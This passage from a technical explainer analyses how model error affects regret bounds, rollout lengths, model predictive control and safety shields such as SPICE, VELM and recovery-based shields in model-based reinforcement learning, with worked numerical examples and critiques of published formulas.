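The usual bound is almost uninformative at ε_T = 0.02 and completely uninformative beyond about 0.0202, where it exceeds the maximum value of 100. Lobel and Parr show that the usual bound is the best linear approximation to theirs as the errors approach zero, so the two nearly agree for small errors. Their tighter bound therefore helps least at the small errors for which the guarantee is most useful. Guaranteeing a gap below 1% of the maximum value still requires a model with a total variation distance of about 0.0001 per step. To ensure that accuracy with 95% confidence and 100 possible next states, the Hoeffding bound for visit counts would require about 3.6 billion tries of each action in each state.

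*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a tighter analysis of the same quantities is impossible, so further progress has to come from training models differently. Another option is to make stronger assumptions about the system. In the two-state example, one wrong transition loses all future reward, while a car whose speed is slightly off can usually correct it within seconds.

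### Why planning can double the gap

The simulation lemma compares two predictions for the same policy. Regret compares two policies in the real world. Let π⋆ be the best policy for the true dynamics and π̂ the best policy for the model, and let Ĵ be the return that the model predicts. Adding and subtracting the model's predictions for both policies gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

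The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest predicted return. The other two brackets are each at most G, so the loss from planning with the wrong model is at most 2G.

Suppose G is 10, and the model predicts a return of 50 for a motorway route that earns 60 and a return of 51 for a back road that earns 41. The planner chooses the back road and earns 19 less than it would have on the motorway. The loss approaches 2G only when the model underestimates the return of the best policy and overestimates that of a worse one, each by nearly G.

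For ε_T = 0.002 and γ = 0.99, the loss is therefore at most about 18 out of 100. Doubling the tight bound doesn't always give another tight one, though. For ε_T = 0.2, the doubled bound is about 182, which is more than any policy can lose.

The argument also requires a planner that finds the best policy for the model. Any shortfall in planning adds to the loss. A safety constraint creates a harder problem, because the planner can then choose only policies that are safe under the model. If a model error makes π⋆ look unsafe, the planner must exclude it, and the middle bracket can become positive. In that case, the simulation lemma alone does not bound a safe learner's regret.

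### Old data, new policy

The simulation lemma requires a bound on the model's error in every state, but a model with low average error on data from earlier policies may be less accurate in the states that a new policy visits.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, included this shift in a lower bound on the true return. If the old policy π_D collected the data and π is the new policy, then

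J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − 2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² − 4r_max ε_π/(1−γ)

Here r_max is the largest reward. The model error ε_m is the total variation distance between the model and the true dynamics, averaged over the states the old policy visits at the time step where this average is largest. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the old and new policies' action distributions.

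The proof uses the true return of the old policy as an intermediate term. It first compares the new and old policies under the true dynamics, where only the policies differ. It then compares the old policy under the true dynamics with the new policy in the model, where both the dynamics and the policies differ. The bound therefore counts the policy shift twice. It guarantees that the new policy has a higher true return than the old one whenever the new policy's predicted return exceeds the old policy's true return by more than the subtracted terms.

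In practice those terms are very large. Suppose the model is perfect on the old data, so ε_m = 0, with γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1. If the new policy chooses a different action with probability 0.01 in each state, the bound subtracts 400 from a return that can't exceed 100. A deterministic policy that changes its action in even one state has a policy shift of 1, and the bound subtracts 40,000.

Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, object to the policy-shift term for this reason. With an almost perfect model, they argue, an agent should be free to search among all policies, including those far from the old one. They prove a different bound:

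J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − (2r_max/(1−γ)) Σ γ^t δ_t

where δ_t is the model's average error at step t of the trips that the new policy takes inside the model. The old policy no longer appears. But the agent cannot measure δ_t, because it has no real outcomes to compare with those imaginary trips. Pan and colleagues therefore limit where the agent uses the model. Their algorithm estimates the error of each simulated step from the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, ranks the steps, and keeps only a chosen fraction with the lowest estimates. This makes the distribution shift less harmful in practice, but the ranking doesn't show how large the errors are in the steps that remain.

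### Compounding error

A rollout is a simulated run in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Total variation distance can only grow to 1 along a rollout, but the physical distance between the predicted and true states can keep growing. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L per step. Without noise, the error after H steps is at most

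ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the growth as roughly εL^H/(L−1) when L is above 1. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the limits are:

| L | Error after 100 steps, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 138 |

L depends on the policy as well as the machine. If a car's speed controller removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, L is 0.9 for the speed, and old errors fade. When L is below 1, the return bound is also much tighter than the simulation lemma's. If a state error of size d changes the reward by at most cd, the gap in return is at most cε/((1−L)(1−γ)), which contains only one factor of the effective horizon. When L is above 1, a limit on the one-step error gives only a weak limit on the error over a long rollout.

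To reduce compounding, Janner and colleagues used branched rollouts. These start from real states in the agent's data and run for only k steps in the model. After some simplification, their bound subtracts

2r_max [γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)² + 2ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)]

One more model step reduces the first term by γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) but raises the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is at least twice as much. Taken literally, the bound is therefore best at k = 0, when the agent doesn't use the model.

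This is because the proof allows the model to become much worse as soon as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured how the model's error actually grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. They then replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with an estimate of the model's error under the new policy, ε_m′, and dropped the middle term. Another step then improves the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. If γ = 0.99 and ε_m′ is half of ε_π, the best rollout length is 69 steps. But ε_m′ is linearly extrapolated from measurements near the old policy, so the revised bound can guide design but is not guaranteed to hold.

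They tested rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule increased the length from 1 to 15 steps during training, though a constant length of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them gave worse policies than training on shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. Short rollouts were the standard advice for several years afterwards.

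### Longer rollouts in 2025 and 2026

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) challenges that advice for agents that learn from a fixed set of data. When a rollout stops after H steps, the agent estimates the rest of the return with a learned value function, which often overestimates the value of actions missing from the data. With γ = 0.99, this estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and only 0.13 after 200. A longer rollout therefore replaces value-function error with model error, which can be smaller.

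Their algorithm ends a rollout when the disagreement among 100 networks exceeds the highest level found on the training data. A quarter of its rollouts typically lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to the 90th percentile, rollouts became shorter, and the average score on 12 locomotion data sets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the agent overestimated its values. On AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, the method scored only 28.8, against 64.9 for the best other model-based method.

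*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of predictions instead. Its model takes ten actions at once and predicts the state after the tenth, so a 100-step rollout needs ten predictions. On a long simulated puzzle for a robot arm, the agent succeeded 99% of the time, while the other model-based methods reached 1% at most. On the largest maze for a simulated humanoid, the agent never succeeded, while one model-free method reached 82%. Park and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to foot contacts, which change the motion abruptly and are hard to predict. Lengthening the chunks eventually stops helping, because the model has to predict the result of many actions without seeing any state in between.

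Longer rollouts are not always better, however. In a driving task, *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports the best returns with rollouts of 5 steps and overestimated values with longer ones, whereas Ni and colleagues found overestimation with short rollouts. This difference may arise partly because Ni and colleagues end each rollout where the networks start to disagree, while *Dreamer-SAC* fixes the length in advance. The effect of longer rollouts also depends on the quality of the model. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer rollouts produced better robot policies within the range it tested, but an alternative type of model gave severely corrupted predictions by step 100 on the longest tasks.

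These results also raise a problem for the theory, which starts from one-step error. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, compared ways of training a model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Models trained to predict one step ahead were the most accurate at one step, but at 100 steps, or two seconds, their error was 2.6 times that of models trained on their own eight-step rollouts. How many steps ahead a model was trained to predict also determined whether it amplified or damped its own errors, much as errors grow when L is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Setting the smallest 30% of a model's weights to zero preserved 90% of its skill at one step, but only 39% at 100 steps.

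Better predictions did not reliably lead to better policies either. Singh made 18 copies of a published model and trained them further. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original at one and eight steps, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Distribution shift may be the reason, since a robot that is still learning visits states unlike those in the test data. The study covers one robot and one gait, only in simulation, so the numbers may not carry over to other systems.

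In the same study, ensemble disagreement ranked the errors of 100-step rollouts well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian estimate. Such disagreement can help an agent decide when to end a rollout, but it cannot serve as ε in a regret bound. A review of learned dynamics models, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), concludes that several methods reduce compounding error but none eliminates it.

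### How far ahead to plan

Model predictive control (MPC) plans N steps ahead, applies only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Each plan starts from the real state, so prediction errors compound only within a plan. Certainty-equivalence MPC computes each plan as if the model were correct. A longer plan takes more of the future into account, but its later steps rely on less accurate predictions.

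Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024) put both effects into one bound in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*. They consider systems that can be nonlinear but have no random noise, and in which only the parameters are unknown. The parameter estimates are wrong by at most ε. The goal is to bring the system to a target state at the lowest total cost. They assume a known state and action at which the system stays put whatever the parameters are. One of their examples is cruise control. The analysis allows limits on actions, such as a maximum brake pressure, but not on states, such as a speed limit.

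They measure performance by a competitive ratio, the total cost of the controller divided by the lowest possible cost for someone who knows the true system and plans infinitely far ahead. A ratio of 1.1 means 10% more cost. The bound has the form

ratio ≤ (1 + β)/(1 − e − α)

The term e is the effect of looking only N steps ahead, and it shrinks like 1/N. The other two terms come from the parameter error. α measures how much a wrong next state changes the cost of the plan, and β, which is bounded, measures how much the wrong parameters change the best predicted cost. If e = 0.1 and α = β = 0.05, the controller's cost is at most 24% higher than the ideal controller's. The theorem requires e + α to be below 1, which also guarantees that the system reaches its target.

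The effect of a longer plan depends on L, the factor by which the dynamics can multiply a state error. For small parameter errors with a proportional effect on the dynamics, the extra cost is of the following order:

| L | Extra cost in the bound |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1/N + Nε |
| Equal to 1 | 1/N + N⁴ε |
| Above 1 | 1/N + L^(4N) ε |

A longer plan always improves the bound if the model is perfect (ε = 0), but with an imperfect model the best plan length is finite. If ε = 0.0001 and the omitted constants were 1, the best length would be 100 steps for L below 1, but only 5 for L equal to 1. For L above 1, the error term grows exponentially with plan length, so planning far ahead can make the guarantee useless even with a good model.

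The 1/N term also strongly affects the result. For L below 1, choosing the best N leaves an extra cost of order √ε, so a model 100 times as accurate reduces it only tenfold. Liu and colleagues note that the 1/N term becomes exponentially small if engineers already have a controller that brings the system to its target exponentially fast from nearby states. A much shorter plan is then enough, and the extra cost is nearly proportional to ε. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the loss can be smaller still, falling with the square of the model error when that error is small.

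Liu and colleagues say that their bounds are too conservative to predict performance, and they recommend the computed plan length only as a rough starting point for tuning. A controller may work well even with a parameter error that violates their stability condition. They leave out limits on the state because compounding errors could push the real system past a limit even when the plan stays within it. Preventing that generally requires a safety margin, which a controller lacks if it plans as though its model were exact.

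## How model error affects safety checks

A shield can allow for model error by assuming that every prediction is off by the full model error bound, in the most dangerous direction. These worst-case errors add up over several steps, so a shield that predicts further ahead needs a wider safety margin. If it predicts far enough ahead, the margin can rule out every action, including safe ones.

### How SPICE finds a safe action

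SPICE is an algorithm by Anderson and colleagues. At every step, it takes the policy's proposed action u* and searches for the nearest action that is safe over the next H steps, where H is the safety horizon.

The calculation starts by simplifying the learned model. Near the current state and the proposed action, SPICE replaces it with a linear formula:

next state = Ax + Bu + c + Δ

Here x is the state and u the action. The matrices A and B and the vector c describe the slope and level of the model at that point. Each component of Δ is unknown but lies between −ε and ε. For the result to hold on a real car, ε must be large enough to cover both the linear formula's error relative to the learned model and the learned model's error relative to the car.

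SPICE then works backwards from the safety constraint, using Edsger Dijkstra's idea of a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If a program adds 1 to x, the weakest precondition for a positive output is x > −1. SPICE treats the dynamics as the program and starts from the requirement that all H future states be safe. It substitutes the linear formula for the last state, setting each error to ε or −ε, whichever is worse for safety. It repeats this for each earlier state until the conditions contain only the current state and the H actions.

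Finally, SPICE searches for a list of H actions that meets these conditions and whose first action is as close as possible to u*. This search is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The agent takes only the first action, then repeats the calculation at the next step.

SPICE needs a safe region that has flat sides or is made up of several regions that do, such as the areas on either side of an obstacle. If there are several, the plan must stay inside one of them for all H steps. This rules out some safe plans, but without this restriction the number of cases would grow exponentially with H.

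### The margin for a longer plan

In the paper's car example, the speed is 0.9, the limit is 1 and the error is at most 0.01 per step. With H = 2, the conditions on the accelerations a₀ and a₁ are

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1

These simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. When the policy proposes a₀ = 1, the paper gives 0.8 as the nearest safe action. That is correct only if the car cannot brake, which seems to be the case in the paper's diagram. If a₁ can be negative, the nearest safe action is 0.9, as long as the car then brakes by at least 0.1.

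For a longer plan, the condition at step k is that the first k accelerations add up to no more than 1 − 0.1k:

| Step k | Margin for error | Largest total acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.11 | −0.1 |

At step 10, the margin equals the gap between the car's speed and the limit. From step 11, the total planned change in speed must be negative, so every acceptable plan includes braking, even if the car never accelerates. If the car cannot brake, no 11-step plan passes the check.

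Whether this caution is excessive depends on the kind of error. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01, a car that holds its speed has about a 1 in 80 billion chance of exceeding the limit at step 11. But if the model omits a slight downhill slope that adds 0.01 at every step, the car will certainly exceed it. The worst-case margin covers both cases, but a margin based on independent errors covers only the first.

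The margin is also wide because SPICE plans a fixed list of actions, without accounting for the corrections the real car will make when it measures its speed again after each step. If a controller halves any deviation from the planned speed at every step, the accumulated error stays below 0.02 however long the plan is.

A short horizon can also make a check detect danger too late. A car that brakes from 30 m/s to 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs two seconds, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. A five-step check looks only half a second ahead, so it would not detect the lower speed limit until the car could no longer slow down in time, and no action would pass. In one of the paper's examples, a robot's next position depends on its current velocity but not on its current action, so a one-step check of position cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

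### What the safety theorem guarantees

The safety theorem for SPICE relies on these assumptions:

- For every state and action, the real next state is within ε of the model's prediction with probability at least 1 − δ_M.
- The linear formula, with its error range, contains the model's prediction for every state the system can reach within H steps.
- The check stays feasible at every step from the starting state onwards.

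The state after i steps, for i up to H, is then safe with probability at least (1 − δ_M)^i. This holds because the worst-case calculation is valid, and the shield's actions are safe, as long as every prediction is within ε. Each prediction is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ_M, whatever happened before, so the probabilities multiply. The theorem needs the third assumption, which appears only in the paper's appendix, because a car one metre from a wall at full speed is in a safe state but will still crash.

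The guarantee weakens quickly with the number of steps. The table extends the same calculation to longer horizons, assuming that the check stays feasible throughout:

| Steps | Guaranteed safety if δ_M = 0.01 | δ_M needed for 99% safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00001 |

A model that is right 99% of the time gives practically no guarantee of safety over a long trip. For 1,000 steps, the lower limit on the probability of avoiding a crash is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The actual probability can be higher, because a bad prediction does no harm when the car is far below the speed limit.

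The first assumption is also stronger than it may appear, because δ_M bounds the probability of a wrong prediction in each state, not the share of states in which the model is wrong. If the model's predictions of braking on wet roads are always off by more than ε, δ_M has to be close to 1 even if wet roads are rare.

The last column of the table comes from solving (1 − δ_M)^H ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure over H steps:

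δ_M ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H)

For small δ this is roughly δ/H. Anderson and colleagues print a different formula, δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H − 1), which does not follow from the theorem. For 99% safety over five steps, it permits a δ_M of up to 0.98. If predictions could fail 98% of the time, the theorem would guarantee safety after five steps with a probability of only 0.02⁵, about 3 in a billion. The printed formula also becomes more lenient as the horizon grows, when it should become stricter. Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, repeat it with exp(H) instead of exp(H − 1). The mistake does not affect the theorem, but an engineer who relied on the formula could accept a nearly useless model.

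A shield can also estimate the probability of a violation instead of planning for the worst case. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) simulate many trips in a learned model and count how many stay safe. They use a version of the simulation lemma to show that the estimate for n steps can be accurate to about ε if the model's total variation distance from the true dynamics is at most ε/n in every state. Here ε is a probability. An accuracy of 0.01 over five steps requires a distance of at most 0.002, the same figure as for δ_M. They call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

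### How SPICE performed

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on ten simulated control tasks, using nine random seeds for each and a horizon of five steps. They compared it with two other methods. The first was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which learns without a dynamics model. The second used the same learning algorithm as SPICE, but its shield was a neural network trained to predict the long-term risk of each action. The researchers wrote their own implementation of the second method because the original code was not available.

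No method had any violations on two of the tasks. These are the violations during training on the other eight:

| Task | CPO | Neural risk predictor | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
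| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |

On average, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than the neural risk predictor. These averages are geometric means of the ratios for each task, so a few very large improvements strongly affect them. Without the mountain car and obstacle tasks, SPICE averaged only about 8% fewer violations than the neural predictor. In total, SPICE had 4,607 violations, 44% fewer than the neural predictor's 8,181.

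SPICE did worse than the neural predictor on adaptive cruise control, car racing and obstacle 2. The paper suggests this may be because the linear formula can be a poor approximation of the model, and because a five-step check misses dangers that develop more slowly, which a prediction of long-term risk may catch. SPICE's returns were close to CPO's on most tasks and about the same as the neural predictor's.

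The violations do not contradict the theorem, whose assumptions need not hold in these tests and which does not cover the unshielded first policy.

Tests confirmed that very short and very long horizons can both reduce safety. A horizon of one step was generally unsafe because the agent could easily reach a state with no safe action left. On the obstacle task, violations fell as the horizon grew. On several other tasks, including adaptive cruise control and mountain car, very long horizons increased violations because the accumulated error margin sometimes left no acceptable plan. SPICE then switched to a simple backup controller that could not always keep the system safe. Five steps worked well on most tasks, though tuning the horizon for each task could improve the results.

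### Checking a region for the whole task

Wang and Zhu's method, VELM, avoids both the linear approximation and the short horizon. It learns the dynamics as an explicit formula built from operations such as multiplication and sine. It then finds a simple controller that imitates the neural policy and computes a region containing every state this controller could reach during the whole task, allowing for model error. If the entire region is safe, the neural policy may act whenever every possible next state stays inside it, and the simple controller takes over when one might not. The simple controller always provides a safe action within the region, so the check cannot become infeasible while the error bound holds.

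On ten tasks with five seeds each, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. Its shield also changed fewer actions. On CartPole, for example, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, it changed 12% of actions, compared with 81% for SPICE. Frequent changes can reduce the reward, and SPICE's regret bound includes a term for them. In these tests, SPICE earned substantially less reward than an algorithm that ignored safety, while VELM usually matched that algorithm.

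The comparison may favour VELM, because simulators often compute their dynamics from formulas of the kind it searches for. Such formulas may not fit a real machine with worn parts as well. VELM also sets ε just large enough to cover the errors in its data so far, so a larger error in an unvisited state could invalidate the guarantee. Its safety theorem has the same form as SPICE's, (1 − δ_M)^t after t steps, but applies over the full length of the task. For a task of 200 steps, 99% safety requires a δ_M of about 0.00005.

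### Margins that follow recent errors

The adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues sets its margin from recent prediction errors. Let ν be a measure of safety, such as a robot's distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required clearance. The shield scores each candidate action as

score = predicted ν − 2LΓₜ

Γₜ is the current conformal error bar for the predicted state, and L limits how fast ν can change with position. The factor of 2 accounts for possible errors in the predictions for both the robot and the obstacle. If L = 1 and Γₜ = 0.05 metres, the predicted ν must be more than 0.1 metres. If the floor becomes slippery and Γₜ grows to 0.2 metres, the predicted ν must be more than 0.4 metres.

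The shield skips this calculation when the robot is far from danger. Otherwise it samples several actions from the policy and chooses at random among the highest-scoring ones that pass. If none pass, it takes the highest-scoring action, which may be unsafe. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead to limit compounding error.

The theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps:

share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

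Here δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds Γₜ, and ε̄ is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the check. In the experiments δ was 0.02, so the bound is 2%, or 20 unsafe steps in 1,000, if some action always passes. If no action passes on 5% of steps, the bound rises to 6.9%. The theorem does not bound ε̄ itself, so it does not rule out the robot entering states with no safe way out.

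Even the 2% figure is a weak guarantee for these tasks. Without any shield, the learning algorithm that Kwon and colleagues started from was unsafe on 0.6% to 2.5% of steps, and it stayed below 2% on five of the eight tasks. Each episode also begins with 100 steps in which the shield collects errors and does not yet apply the conformal margin. Those steps don't affect an average over infinitely many steps, but they are a tenth of a 1,000-step episode.

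The main experiments combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from unsafe actions. Kwon and colleagues tested the combination on simulated robots with friction, mass and other properties outside the range used in training, and with more obstacles. It consistently gave one of the best trade-offs between return and safety, and made episodes 5% to 45% slower to run. Results were less consistent in a separate test of settings. The combined method had a lower rate of unsafe steps than the original algorithm on six of the eight tasks with five candidate actions, but on only four tasks with ten. Each method was run with three seeds, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. The researchers attribute the inconsistent results mainly to large prediction errors, which can give an unsafe action a high safety score.

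### Keeping a way back

Goodall's recovery-based shield uses a backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system safe, both supplied before learning starts. The learned policy may leave the region, but before each action the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and then handed over to the backup controller. It allows the action only if the predicted states, with their margins, remain safe and return to the region within N steps.

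If an action fails the check, the backup controller takes over. The previous check has already shown, with high probability, that this controller can bring the system back from the current state, so the shield always has a fallback. SPICE has no such guarantee when its check becomes infeasible.

The margin comes from the predicted spread of each future state, which a Gaussian process provides. For an upper limit b on one component of the state, the check is

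predicted value + z × standard deviation ≤ b

The multiplier z depends on εₜ, the probability of failure allowed at each step. The default is z = 3.82 for εₜ = 0.0001. To detect such rare failures by simulation with 99% confidence, the shield would need about 46,000 runs per check. The formula takes the same time however small εₜ is.

If the errors are independent, this margin grows with the square root of the number of steps, unlike SPICE's. In the speed example, uniform errors of up to 0.01 have a standard deviation of about 0.0058, which gives a margin of 0.022 after one step. The margin fills the gap of 0.1 between the car's speed and the limit at step 21, whereas SPICE's fills it at step 10. But if the car gains an extra 0.01 at every step on an unmodelled slope, the accumulated error exceeds the margin from step 5.

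If the failure probabilities εₜ allowed at each step add up to ε over T steps, the theorem guarantees safety throughout with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the Gaussian process is calibrated. With εₜ = 0.0001, this bound is 98% for 200 steps and 90% for 1,000. These figures match most of the bounds printed with the results, although their caption gives εₜ as 0.00001. To cover an unlimited number of steps, the engineer can reduce εₜ over time so that the sum stays finite. For a total ε of 0.1, one schedule in the paper would require a margin of about 5.6 standard deviations at step 1,000.

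These percentages depend on the tails of the predicted distribution, which the theorem assumes is Gaussian. Goodall's own tests found small departures from a Gaussian at most of the later steps in the obstacle tasks. The formula for z is also exact only for a single limit at a single moment. In four dimensions, a region extending 3.82 standard deviations from the centre contains about 99.4% of a Gaussian distribution, not 99.99%, and each check covers several future steps. The true guarantee is therefore weaker than the theorem states.

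In simulation, the shield had no violations at the end of training on any of ten tasks, with five seeds each. On seven of them it also had the highest return, or tied for it, among the methods with no violations, even though two of the competing methods were given the exact dynamics. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process was properly calibrated. Staying safe could also mean a much lower return. On a version of CartPole that rewarded movement, the shielded agent had a return of 31, while CPO had a return of 152 and stayed safe with probability 0.98.

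The most extreme result was on Hopper, the one-legged robot, where the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never controlled the robot. The region in which the backup controller could keep the robot upright was very small, and the researchers had estimated it from simulated runs rather than proved it safe. The robot earned 1,000, the full reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps, but nothing for moving forward.

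## A regret bound for a shielded learner, term by term

A shield affects what an agent learns as well as what it does. When the shield replaces an action, the agent observes the result of the replacement and learns little about its own proposal. SPICE's regret theorem has a term for this effect, along with terms for model error and for the ordinary errors of reinforcement learning. Over T policy updates, the average regret of the shielded policies against the best safe policy is

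O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_R ζ + ε_m + ε_π)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | Number of policy updates |
| σ | Typical random error in the gradient, the estimated direction in which to change the policy |
| ε | Projection error: how far the shield's choice can be from the nearest safe policy |
| β | Systematic error from estimating the gradient with a limited sample |
| L_R | The most that the return can change per unit of change in the policy |
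| ζ | Intervention rate: the probability that the shield changes an action |
| ε_m | Largest KL divergence between the model and the true dynamics |
| ε_π | Largest total variation distance between the policy that collects the data and the policy in training |

The ε in this formula is not the ε in SPICE's safety check, which limits the error of a predicted state.

### The two methods behind the proof

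*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to learn policies written as short programs, which are easier to verify than neural networks but harder to improve in small steps. Its method improves a neural policy in small steps instead, then searches for a program that imitates it, and repeats. SPICE's proof uses the paper's regret bound for this loop.

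*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to safety. Its method, REVEL, pairs a neural network with a simple shield. At intervals during training, REVEL replaces the shield with a new one that imitates the network and is formally proven safe. The lemma about shield interventions in SPICE's proof comes from this paper.

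REVEL needs a hand-written model. For each of ten test tasks, the researchers used the physics of the system to write worst-case limits on the next state, and built the first shield by hand. The limits stay fixed, so training data cannot narrow them. Verification is also slow. On eight of the tasks, building new shields took 87% of the training time on average.

SPICE learns its model from data instead. The first three terms of its regret bound already appear in REVEL's, and the last two, ε_m and ε_π, come from learning the model.

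### From gradient steps to a regret bound

The proof treats each policy as a point in a space, so that any two policies have a distance between them. One update has three steps:

1. Estimate the gradient ĝ of the return at the current policy π.
2. Move to h = π + ηĝ, where η is the learning rate. This policy may be unsafe.
3. Project h, which means replacing it with the nearest safe policy. In SPICE, the shield does this.

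This is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that also allows other measures of distance. With ordinary distance, the proof takes only a few lines. Let π⋆ be the best safe policy and D the largest distance between two policies. The gradient step changes the squared distance to π⋆ as follows:

‖h − π⋆‖² = ‖π − π⋆‖² − 2η⟨ĝ, π⋆ − π⟩ + η²‖ĝ‖²

The inner product ⟨ĝ, π⋆ − π⟩ is large when the gradient points towards π⋆. If the safe policies form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two safe policies is also safe, an exact projection cannot increase the distance to π⋆. A projection with error ε adds at most 2εD to the squared distance.

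The proof also needs the return to be concave, meaning that the average of two policies earns at least the average of their returns. The regret of π is then at most ⟨∇J(π), π⋆ − π⟩, where ∇J(π) is the true gradient. An update from a policy with high regret therefore moves a long way towards π⋆. There can't be many such updates, because the distance to π⋆ was at most D to begin with. Adding up T updates and dividing by T gives

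average regret ≤ D²/(2ηT) + εD/η + ηq²/2 + bD

Here q² is the mean squared length of the gradient estimate, and b is its bias, the distance between its average and the true gradient. Suppose D = q = 1 and there is no bias or projection error. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 after 100 updates with η = 0.1, and 0.01 after 10,000 updates with η = 0.01.

Projection error limits this improvement. Smaller steps reduce the third term but increase the second, because each step makes less progress but still adds a projection error. The best learning rate balances the two terms, which puts ε under a square root. If ε = 0.01, even unlimited training leaves an average regret of up to √0.02, or about 0.14.

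Verma and colleagues write σ where this derivation has q, but q also includes the length of the true gradient. Taken literally, their formula would give zero regret after a single update if the gradient estimates were exact. The O notation hides this difference because the length of the true gradient counts as a constant.

### Three sources of bias

The bias b has three parts in SPICE. The proof simply assumes a limit β on the part that comes from sampling.

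The second part comes from the shield. Let Z be 1 when the shield accepts an action and 0 when it changes it, so that ζ is the average of 1 − Z. The full gradient is E[v], where v is the contribution of a single step. When REVEL's shield changes an action, the new action doesn't depend on the network, so the step contributes nothing and the learner obtains only E[Zv]. The bias is the missing part, E[(1 − Z)v], and its size is at most Kζ, where K is the largest contribution of any single step.

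The published proof is longer and has a gap. It splits E[Zv] into E[Z]E[v] and a covariance, bounds the covariance by a constant that does not shrink with ζ, and then drops this constant from the final result. As written, the proof would allow a bias even if the shield never intervened. The direct argument closes the gap, but its bound has K in place of L_R. Suppose the shield intervenes on the 10% of steps when a car is close to the speed limit. Each of these steps would contribute 10 to the gradient, and each other step contributes 1. The full gradient is 1.9 and the learner obtains 0.9, so it loses more than half the gradient even though the shield changes only 10% of the actions.

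SPICE's shield picks the nearest safe action. If 0.9 is the largest safe acceleration, proposals of 1 and 5 both become 0.9, and a small change to either has no effect. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Some information can survive when an action has several components, because the projection removes only the part of a change that points across the safety boundary. For example, a shield that limits acceleration can leave the steering as the network proposed it.

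The third part comes from the model. The gradient depends on Q, the return that follows each action, and the learner estimates Q from simulated trips. Anderson and colleagues bound the error in Q with a lemma by Janner and colleagues, which gives a gradient bias of order ε_m + ε_π. They assume that real and simulated trips visit the same states. Correcting this adds another term of the same order, which changes only the hidden constant in the result.

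Adding the three parts gives b = O(β + L_R ζ + ε_m + ε_π), and substituting this into the mirror-descent bound gives the theorem.

### The bound has a floor

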